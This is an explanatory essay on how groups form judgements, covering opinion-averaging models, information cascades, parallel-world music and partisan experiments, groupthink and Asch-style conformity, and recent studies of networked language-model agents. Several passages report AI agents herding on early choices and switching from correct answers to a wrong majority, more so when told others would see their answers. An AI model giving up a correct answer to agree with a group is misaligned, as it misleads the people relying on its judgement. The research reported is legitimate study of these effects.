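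On a question of fact, we can ask how accurate the final view is. Suppose each member starts with the truth plus an independent error of variance σ², and the errors are zero on average. The error of the consensus then has variance

σ² × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

For A, B and C this is 0.41σ², so the three are together only as accurate as 2.5 independent people whose guesses count equally.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that as such a network grows, everyone's view converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. The sum of squared influences in the formula is at least the square of the largest influence and, because the influences add up to 1, at most the largest influence itself. The sum therefore shrinks to zero if and only if the largest influence does.

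If all ties are mutual and members give all their neighbours equal weight, a member's influence is proportional to their number of ties. The members then reach a bad judgement only if one of them keeps a fixed share of all the ties however large the network grows. In less regular networks, a small group can spoil the result if everyone gives it some weight, even through intermediaries and even if it is nobody's only source.

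Golub and Jackson also point out that quick agreement doesn't mean the group is accurate. Members agree after a single round whether they all listen only to one person or all give everyone's views equal weight. In the first case they adopt that person's error, and in the second they settle on the average of their initial views.

This condition can't correct an error that most members shared at the start. For values, it guarantees only that no single member's initial view dominates the outcome.

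### Members who hold on and members who stop listening

Real groups often go on disagreeing, and two standard changes to DeGroot's model explain how. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen let members stay attached to their first views:

new view = λ × (weighted average of current views) + (1 − λ) × first view

If λ is 0.8 for all three villagers, A settles at about 5.9 hours and B and C at about 3.9. Everyone has moved, but the disagreement is permanent, so the group still needs an aggregation rule to act.

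Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published the other change in 2002. In their model, members average only the views within a certain distance of their own. Suppose six villagers want 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 hours. If they tolerate differences of up to 2 hours, the first three agree on 1 and the others on 7 after one round, and the two camps never influence each other. If they tolerate up to 4 hours, the villagers at 2 and 6 listen to each other and gradually draw the camps together, until all six agree on 4. A modest change in tolerance can therefore determine whether a group settles on one view or two.

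### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's earlier answers on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two. They earned money only for accuracy, so copying others earned them more only if it brought them closer to the truth.

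When students saw others' guesses, their own guesses drew much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Since a group's squared error is its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, individual students must have become more accurate on average. The correct answer also moved toward the edge of the range of guesses, so someone consulting the group could more easily miss it. The students also became more confident.

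Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They put people recruited online into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the sweets in a jar. Participants answered three times and, before each revision, saw the average of their neighbours' latest guesses. In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbours. Another 13 groups formed a star, in which one person was everybody else's only neighbour. In eight further groups, members had no contact with one another. The table gives the error of each group's average guess, in standard deviations of the first guesses.

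| Network | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, when the central guess pulled toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, when the central guess pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The error of the group's mean fell in 12 of the 13 groups in which each member had four neighbours. DeGroot's model doesn't predict this if every member puts the same weight on their own guess, because averaging doesn't change the group's mean when everyone also has the same number of neighbours. Becker and colleagues found that people with less accurate guesses revised them more, even when they were equally far from their neighbours' average, which gave the more accurate guessers more influence.

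Two villagers might try to guess how many people work at a tannery that employs 50. One starts at 50 and the other at 80, and in each round both move to a weighted average of their two current guesses. If the first puts 80% of the weight on their own guess and the second only 40%, the first has three times as much influence, and they settle on 57.5 instead of the simple average of 65.

How well the star networks did depended on who was in the middle. A group can't easily choose the right person, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with correlations of about 0.03 to 0.04.

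### Why the results differ

Network shape alone can't explain the disagreement, because nobody was central in the Zurich groups either. The questions probably matter more. A few students guessed far too high, so the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true number 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured each group's error with the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme guesses, but they showed students the ordinary average.

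*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in all. Groups with more concentrated influence ended up more accurate when the first guesses included a long tail of very high ones, while groups with more equal influence did better when the guesses were spread more evenly around their centre. In an equal network, a few wild guesses can pull the average far from the truth, but a central member picked at random is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. An earlier model of the Zurich data, in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), likewise implied that a group's starting accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps.

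This is a weak argument for putting someone at the centre, since a group can get much of the same protection by taking the median guess. The two experiments' results are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. The Zurich groups' error fell slightly, partly because the inflated averages shown on the screen raised low guesses. The improvement in the even networks was only 0.08 standard deviations.

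On a question of value, an observer could see the members converge and grow more confident in the same way, but could not check whether their error had gone down.

### Which model fits AI agents?

Researchers have begun fitting these models to groups of language-model agents. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds. Each copy started with a different attitude, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and software scored the tone of its messages. Copies of DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model almost exactly, while copies of Mistral Large fitted it worst. But the researchers instructed the agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to asking for an average. The language models also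 had no earlier opinion of Noah to return to.

They do have opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control, the topics that Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, gave to networks of 30 agents. They tested eight models of how the agents' views changed. The most useful addition was a leaning b, a position toward which every agent drifts whatever its neighbours say:

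new view = λ₁ × (weighted average of current views) + λ₂ × first view + λ₃ × b

The three λs add up to 1. Including the leaning cut the error in predicting the group's average view by up to 88%. Attachment to first views added very little, and its weight never exceeded 0.04, even though every request for a post restated the agent's starting stance. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours, a gentler version of Hegselmann and Krause's idea, changed the error by a few per cent at most.

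A leaning changes the long-run prediction. If λ₂ is zero and λ₃ is not, every agent ends up at b, wherever it started and whoever it listened to. Three agents in the villagers' positions with a shared leaning toward 8 hours would all finish at 8, and A's privileged place in the network would affect only how they got there. They would agree because they had the same training, but an observer could easily mistake their agreement for the result of a discussion.

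Probine and colleagues caution that b may also reflect the prompts and how they measured opinions. The importance of b also varied by model and topic. Llama 3.1 agents barely responded to their neighbours, while Gemma 3 agents responded strongly on gun control and hardly at all on vaccines. An equation with a single resting point can't describe every group of agents, because some groups in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment agreed on a position contrary to their language model's leaning and kept it.

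### Speed, separation and error

The designer of a network of agents usually decides which agents hear from which others. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level, and a formula combined these with its neighbours' answers before the next round.

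When seven GPT-4o agents that gave most weight to their own judgment were connected in a ring, each with two neighbours, they took 5.1 rounds to agree and were right 79% of the time. When every agent heard all the others, they took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. Extra connections therefore improved both speed and average accuracy. But Han and colleagues found that when the early majority was wrong, well-connected agents were more likely to settle on the wrong answer with high confidence, which left no dissenter to signal that something needed checking.

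Accuracy also depended on how much weight the formula gave an agent's own answer relative to its neighbours' answers. In the fully connected GPT-4o group, accuracy was 74% when an agent's own answer got no weight, peaked at 85% when it got three quarters of the weight, and was 80% when it got all of it. In a star network, the central agent was right 69% of the time when it only pooled the others' answers and 82% of the time when it mostly trusted its own.

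Fewer ties between camps can preserve disagreement. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The agents tended to converge when the network linked those with different opinions, but separate opinions could survive when it mostly linked agents who already agreed. The result resembles Hegselmann and Krause's clusters, but the cause is different, since these agents might have listened to the other side if they had met it. The two language models in the study also behaved differently on comparable networks, so the shape of a network alone doesn't determine the outcome.

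Separation into opposing camps may make a collective less accurate. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated 991 societies of 100 agents with varying mixes of personality. Societies whose members interacted more across opposing camps did better at joint tasks with checkable answers. This is a correlation across societies with different personality mixes, so the mix may have produced both the contact and the accuracy.

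### Ten thousand AI communities

The largest of these studies suggests that discussion can improve a group's answers to one kind of question and shift its answers to another for no evident reason. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran over 10,000 communities of agents, most with 32 members, for eight rounds. Some communities answered mathematics problems with two possible answers, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Others agreed or disagreed with political statements, and each agent had a profile based on a real person. Agents received messages from some neighbours labelled friendly and others labelled unfriendly.

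At first, most agents had weak opinions and gave mixed answers when asked the same question several times. As they exchanged messages, their answers became firmer, and more and more communities reached consensus.

El and colleagues describe this with a version of the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. In its basic form, the probability that agent i says yes is

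P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = β × (Jᵢ₁s₁ + … + Jᵢₙsₙ) + gᵢ

Here sⱼ is +1 if agent j currently says yes and −1 if it says no. Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. β measures how strongly neighbours influence an agent's answer, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The model fit much better when friendly and unfriendly ties could differ in strength. It then predicted agents' next answers with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It did about as well on communities of 64 agents that mixed GPT-5.6-sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

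Agents moved toward the answers of friendly neighbours more strongly than they moved away from those of unfriendly ones, which favours consensus over two opposed camps. Neighbours' influence was also strong compared with the randomness in agents' answers. In a magnet, the same condition makes the atoms line up in one direction or another.

When *Physics of Agents* left neighbours out of its model, the predictions were close to chance for three of the four main language models. Probine and colleagues could often predict well from a leaning without using neighbours, but the two studies scored different things. *Physics of Agents* gave the rare moments when an agent changed its answer as much weight as all the others, and neighbours help explain those changes. Probine and colleagues tracked a whole group's views over time, which a shared leaning can predict even if it is little help in predicting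 who will change next.

Even the fitted model couldn't reliably predict how a particular community would end up. When El and colleagues ran the same agents, network and question four times, the runs often fell into different categories, such as keeping the first majority or overturning it. Two collectives with identical members and ties may therefore reach different views by chance.

Discussion made communities more accurate on mathematics. With all four language models, communities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. Agents with the right answer influenced their neighbours more than agents with the wrong one did, perhaps because a correct solution is easier to defend.

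Political statements can't be marked right or wrong, but the communities' views on them often drifted in the same direction. A majority was more likely to move from left to right than from right to left. El and colleagues suggest that interaction can amplify leanings that the agents inherit from the underlying language model. The agents could also have been responding to better arguments, and the final votes aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The four main language models were all small, so larger ones may drift differently. Each agent's profile, including its politics, stayed the same throughout, so when a majority changed sides, this didn't reflect any change in the views of the people its members were based on.

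## When do early choices lock in a whole group?

Members who average one another's views can go wrong by counting the same opinion several times. Even if they avoid that mistake, they can go wrong together when they choose one after another and see only what earlier members chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this as an information cascade, in which each member sensibly ignores private evidence and copies the members who chose earlier.

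### How a cascade starts

Suppose the villagers decide one at a time whether to buy a filter meant to keep out the tannery's smoke. Before any trials, the filter is as likely to work as not, and at its price it is worth buying if it probably works. Each villager has privately tried one for a night, and a trial gives the right impression 70% of the time. Everyone can see who has bought a filter, but nobody talks about their trial.

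Dora chooses first and knows only how her own trial went, so she buys if it went well. Emil can tell from her choice how her trial went. If his went the same way, he makes the same choice. If it went the other way, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose they both buy, but Fay's trial went badly. Fay knows that Dora's trial went well and that Emil's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. Two purchases in a row are about three times as likely if the filter works as if it doesn't, while Fay's bad trial is only 2.3 times as likely if the filter doesn't work as if it does. Fay should therefore think there is a 57% chance that the filter works, and buy one. She would also have bought one after a good trial, so her purchase reveals nothing about her trial. The next villager knows no more about the earlier trials than Fay did, and so buys one too, whatever their own trial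 showed, as does everyone after that.

If Dora and Emil choose differently, their choices cancel out and Fay is in the position Dora was in. If the filter works, the chances after two villagers are:

- both buy: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
- both decline: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195
- they differ, and the process starts again: 0.21

The village therefore ends up wrongly rejecting the filter with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. If the filter doesn't work, the village is just as likely to end up wrongly buying it. For trials that are right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is

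(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

| Each trial is right | One villager alone is wrong | A long sequence settles on the wrong choice | The majority of three independent voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A million villagers choosing in sequence are less reliable than three who vote independently. If each trial is right 70% of the time, the majority of 101 independent voters would be wrong less than once in 50,000 votes. Adding villagers doesn't make the sequence more reliable, because a cascade has almost always begun by the tenth choice, and after that nobody's trial affects anyone's choice.

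Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members can see one another's evidence. In that group, a villager who buys despite a bad trial still adds that trial to what everyone knows, and enough bad trials will eventually stop the purchases. So members who see only one another's choices can do worse than members who vote without any contact, and worse than members in closer contact who share their evidence.

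### Why cascades break easily

The only evidence behind the cascade is what Dora and Emil did, however many villagers have bought a filter since. Suppose a laboratory publishes a test that is slightly less reliable than one villager's trial, and the filter fails it. A villager whose own trial also went badly now declines, because the two failures together outweigh the first two purchases. One whose trial went well still buys, so choices again reveal how the trials went. A villager with better evidence can also break the cascade. In this example, anyone whose own trial is right more than about 75% of the time should follow its result.

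Agreement that people maintain by punishing dissenters or because they like to conform tends to become firmer as more people join. A cascade doesn't, so it isn't stable in the sense of surviving small disturbances. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village with 84 growers. The share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

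Because cascades are fragile, new public information can correct a group that has settled on the wrong choice. If private signals are right 75% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if, on average, one more signal of the same quality becomes public along the way, and to 98% if ten do.

The order of choices matters too. If Dora's trial is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Emil should copy her whatever his own trial suggests. So should the rest of the village, which is then right only 71% of the time. If hers were right 69% of the time, Emil would follow his own trial, and everyone after him would do better because they could learn from both. A group might therefore want its least informed members to choose first. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that this order would arise on its own, since the best-informed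 people have the least to gain from waiting.

### Do people copy enough to get stuck?

The model assumes that people weigh others' choices correctly. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that real people usually copy too little for a bad choice to last. A group gets stuck on an option only if the next person is at least as likely to choose it as earlier people were:

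probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier choices that went to A

Suppose 15% of people would choose A if left alone, but by accident 95% of the early choices go to A. If later people give equal weight to their own leanings and the crowd's choices, 55% of the next group will choose A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the following group choose it. A keeps losing ground even though the crowd strongly influences every later choice.

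Van de Rijt found the same pattern in a 2007 laboratory test of cascades. Subjects saw one ball drawn from an unknown urn, heard earlier subjects' guesses about which urn it was, and earned money for guessing correctly. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of subjects guessed wrong, compared with 57% when about 64% of the earlier guesses were wrong. Subjects relied on their own ball more than they should have. This probably lost them some money, but it also gave later subjects information that a proper cascade would have hidden.

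### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Ideally, we would test whether early choices decide a group's preferences by starting several similar groups from the same point and comparing the results. The Music Lab experiment did this with songs (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's appeal, meaning its popularity when people choose independently. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

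Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with each world listing them from most to least downloaded. Both times, downloads in every influenced world were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among people choosing independently, and different worlds had different hits. Listing songs by popularity strengthened both effects. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

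Those results describe each world at the end. When van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, the later half matched the songs' appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. Early visitors couldn't try all 48 songs, so many missed the best ones. Later visitors mostly tried songs that were already popular, which tended to be good. The experiment stopped while the worlds still differed, so it doesn't show that they would have fully converged.

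In a harsher test, Salganik and Watts inverted the rankings partway through the experiment, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs of songs where the swap had put the less appealing song ahead, its lead shrank. Among the second half of the visitors who came after the swap, the song that had been the most popular was already getting more downloads than the one that had been the least popular, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in another.

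Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people made seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, paintings and election candidates. They saw false counts that gave the less appealing option about 93% of the earlier choices. About half of the first hundred people chose that option, but on all seven questions a majority eventually preferred the other one. In a separate version, people could choose only between the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had picked, so they had no choice if those two agreed. On two of the seven questions, the group then stayed with the less appealing option. For people, being unable to find the alternatives may therefore contribute more to lock-in than wanting to follow the crowd.

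### Which party supports what

The early lead lasted longer for political positions, which are closer to what we usually mean by values. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten parallel worlds, the colour of each statement showed which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with it.

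Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap between the parties rose from about 10 percentage points without this information to 29 points with it. Among the rest, it rose from 8 to 21 points. But which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to be in support in some worlds and Republicans in others. The later split had a correlation of 0.67 with the positions of the first ten people to answer, but only 0.18 with the results from the independent worlds.

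Unrelated issues also became linked. In one world, most Republicans supported statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, while most Democrats supported statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A commentator there could have invented a philosophy to explain each list. The links were different in other worlds, and the relationships between pairs of issues in one world explained, on average, only 3% of the variation in another. A party's positions can therefore be consistent with one another even if the party holds them only because of who answered first.

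These people had no private evidence about a right answer, so they were not in the kind of information cascade that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described. They may have been following their party out of loyalty. Macy and colleagues encouraged this by choosing issues on which people had weak opinions and asking them to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican".

In a second version, participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement. They had to pick an explanation for their party's position and make their prediction before giving their own opinion. Influence was weaker, and the independent worlds predicted the split better than the first ten people did (0.69 against 0.42). Thinking about the content of an issue may have reduced copying, though the researchers had expected the prediction game to increase it.

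The worlds did not move closer together over time in either version. Macy and colleagues attribute the contrast with Music Lab to what people saw. Every download of an unpopular song changed the counts that the next visitor saw, whereas the colours showed only which party was ahead. A lead of one point looked the same as a lead of forty, so dissenters could not gradually weaken the signal. In van de Rijt's terms, if 62% of people follow the leading party however small its lead, that party's share settles at 62% and it rarely loses the lead. Something similar probably happens outside the laboratory, since people often know which party supports a policy more, but not by how much.

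### Music Lab with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

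For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. The others were split into 16 separate worlds of 720 agents each, where they saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Song titles were in random order in the eight worlds with weak influence, while the most recommended songs came first in the eight with strong influence.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world strayed from independent judgment by its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

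D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)), summed over all the songs

where p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in that world and q(i) is its share among agents choosing independently. D is zero if the shares are the same. On average, it was about nine times the figure for Music Lab's human visitors under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

Those ratios may make the agents look more different from people than they are. D rises steeply when a song that hardly anyone chose independently becomes a hit. With only two songs, D is 0.37 if one goes from 50% to 90% of recommendations, but 1.76 if it goes from 10% to 90%. The agents' independent choices were already more concentrated than people's, so more songs probably started with very small shares. The gap was smaller when measured by the average difference in a song's share between worlds, which doesn't have this problem. By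 that measure, models that reason in writing before they answer were slightly less predictable than people on average, and the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

Correlations between songs' shares also show the influence of early choices. The table compares a song's share in the influenced worlds with its independent appeal, and its share among the first 30 participants with its share among all later participants.

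| | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Under weak influence, people's later choices followed the songs' appeal much more closely than they followed the first 30 visitors' choices. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the least capable model, those early choices predicted the rest almost perfectly under strong influence (0.998), while appeal predicted them poorly (0.118). But the reasoning models stayed closer to their independent preferences under strong influence than people did. People tend to pick songs near the top of any list, and most of the models didn't, so some of the apparent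 copying by people under strong influence may instead reflect a reluctance to scroll.

Fifteen of the 16 human worlds corrected themselves, but the AI worlds did not do so reliably. Some moved toward appeal and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. They might have recovered in a longer experiment. Van de Rijt attributes lasting mistakes among people mainly to hidden alternatives, but that can't fully explain the AI results because the agents could see every title. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, but the worlds still differed from one another almost as much as before.

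More capable models copied less. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability test and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may herd less on a task like this. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, or agents that can argue with and reward one another, could increase herding. Less herding also did not guarantee that a world would correct itself.

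The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab's visitors heard songs and decided whether to keep them, while the agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. No human group did the agents' version of the task, so some of the difference may come from the materials. Each population was also made up of copies of one model, and a mixture might contain more agents willing to go against the counts. The agents were not rewarded for accuracy, and such a reward might have encouraged them to trust their own judgment. These differences matter less for comparisons between models, which all did the same task, or for the finding that a model's agents reached different results in different worlds.

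### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Designers can question an AI agent repeatedly before connecting it to others, which may let them predict some cascades. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, built networks of 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents shared a political post at the start, and the others decided whether to share it after seeing how many of their contacts had. The agents had no private evidence to ignore, so these were cascades in the looser sense of a post spreading from contact to contact.

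The number of early sharers needed for a post to spread depended on the post and the network. In one network, between 6% and 21% of the agents had to start sharing a post before it reached half of them. In a sparser network, a post stating that everybody should have the right to own a gun spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared that post, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For each of the other three posts, the rate was at most 23%. Where most agents have few contacts, a post can spread from a small start only if agents often share it after a single contact does.

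Baumann and Starnini could predict the average size of these cascades by questioning single agents, provided they varied both the number of contacts and the number who had shared. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Forecasts that used only the percentage of contacts who had shared were badly wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

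The agents all used one small model instructed to maximise engagement, so their sharing is weak evidence of what they would endorse. They could only share a post or not, and never had to choose between rival posts. The side a group will take is harder to predict when it depends on who happens to go first. In Macy and colleagues' survey, even someone who knew exactly how each person responds to their party's position could not have predicted which party would support robot lawyers until the first few people had answered.

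## How does pressure to agree distort what a group thinks?

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices because those choices seem to be evidence. But people also go along with a group when they can see that it is wrong, and keep quiet about things the group needs to know, perhaps because they fear looking foolish or disloyal. The group can then decide badly even though its members know enough to decide well.

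### Janis's theory of groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the poor decisions that groups make when they put agreement above critical examination. He wanted to explain failures of American policy, such as President Kennedy's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes the theory as a chain in which certain conditions produce symptoms that lead to bad decisions.

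| Stage | What Janis expected |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The group is close-knit, isolated and made up of similar people. Its leader pushes a view, it has no methodical procedure, and it is under stress from threats or recent failures. |
| Symptoms | Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, censor themselves, believe everyone agrees and shield the group from bad news. |
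| Results | The group considers few options, ignores the risks of its choice, rarely uses experts and makes no backup plan. |

Janis thought close ties were necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He counted a decision as groupthink only if practically all the symptoms were present, along with the conditions and the results. People now use the word much more loosely, often for any group that agreed and turned out to be wrong.

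Janis relied on case studies, contrasting five decisions that went badly with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews later attempts to check the theory against history. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed published accounts of ten decisions and agreed with Janis's classification of the original seven. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted a drive to agree, but close ties and stressful circumstances did not. Another study found that the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working.

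Historical cases are weak evidence because the people who wrote them up knew how each decision had turned out and may have looked harder for faults in the failures. Experiments avoid this problem, but they have given groupthink theory less support. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000 and found support for two, while seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concludes that researchers have adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

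Close ties may even make people more willing to disagree. Aldag cites a 1986 study in which members of more cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people who trust one another find it easier to object. The best-supported part of Janis's theory concerns isolation, domineering leaders and careless procedure.

### Denial that spreads without pressure

The economist Roland Bénabou offered a different explanation in 2013, in which each member's denial is a sensible response to everyone else's. All members receive the same bad news, and each can accept it or deny it. Denial spares them dread but leads them to make worse decisions.

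Suppose three partners own the firm that makes the village's smoke filters, and a test shows that the filters don't work. A partner who accepts this saves 3 by no longer investing, but suffers dread equal to half the loss they expect the other partners to cause them. If the others also stop investing, that loss is 4, so the dread is 2, which is less than the saving. If the others are in denial and keep borrowing in the firm's name, the loss is 10, so the dread is 5, which is more than the saving. Each partner therefore does best by copying the others, whether they accept the truth or deny it.

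In Bénabou's model, one member's denial is contagious when it harms the others, because the harm makes their situation more painful to think about. When one member's optimism benefits the rest, for instance by making that member work harder on a shared task, reality becomes easier for them to face, so denial tends to limit itself. In a hierarchy, denial spreads mostly downward, since a boss's mistakes usually hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt the boss.

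### A wrong majority and a single ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would agree with an answer they could see was wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes the experiment. A participant sat with seven to nine actors and had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The actors answered first, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When a single actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%, although the majority was still large.

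Some participants may have begun to doubt what they saw, which psychologists call informational influence. Others may have known the answer but not wanted to stand out, which is normative influence. In a 1990 version of the experiment, people conformed 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) describes similar tests on 12 AI models that can read images. A model might have to say which of two coloured squares matched a third, after reading other participants' answers. The tests used only images that the model always got right on its own. Even so, models gave the wrong answer more often as more participants gave it, and some ended up following the group almost every time. People's conformity, by contrast, usually levels off after three or four others have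 answered. Most of the models also conformed more when told that the other participants would see their answers. An audience provides no evidence about colours, so this looks like normative influence, whatever causes it inside the model.

Soffer and colleagues tested each of 12 text-based models on questions it had answered correctly alone. This time, the model first saw the answers of seven scripted participants. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer, by how many of the seven gave the right one. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

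| Model size | None right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3–4) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Medium (7–14) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Large (27–72) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A single ally greatly helped Asch's participants but didn't help the small and medium models, which mostly gave up the wrong answer only as it lost its majority. The large models responded slightly to the first ally. Bellina and colleagues found that a few correct answers sharply reduced conformity, but they report this for a 32-billion-parameter model, so the two studies may not conflict.

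An ally could even increase conformity, which rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the wrong majority shared the model's group label and the one correct participant had a different label. Some of these labels were arbitrary, such as "Group Blue". Asking the models to reason in writing before answering cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of the labels. All these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may conform less on questions this easy.

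### Moving further in the same direction

People who speak freely can still push one another toward more extreme views, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Members of each group also became more alike in their views.

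If everyone had averaged their views with equal influence, each group's mean would have stayed where it was. One common explanation for the shift is that people who already lean the same way mostly hear new arguments for their own side. Another is that they adjust their views so that the group will think well of them. In Colorado, the opinions people gave anonymously afterwards had also become more extreme, so they weren't only exaggerating their views in front of one another.

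In the Deliberative Polls, where a mixed group heard both sides, discussion didn't generally increase agreement about the best option. Which way a discussion moves people seems to depend heavily on who takes part and what they hear.

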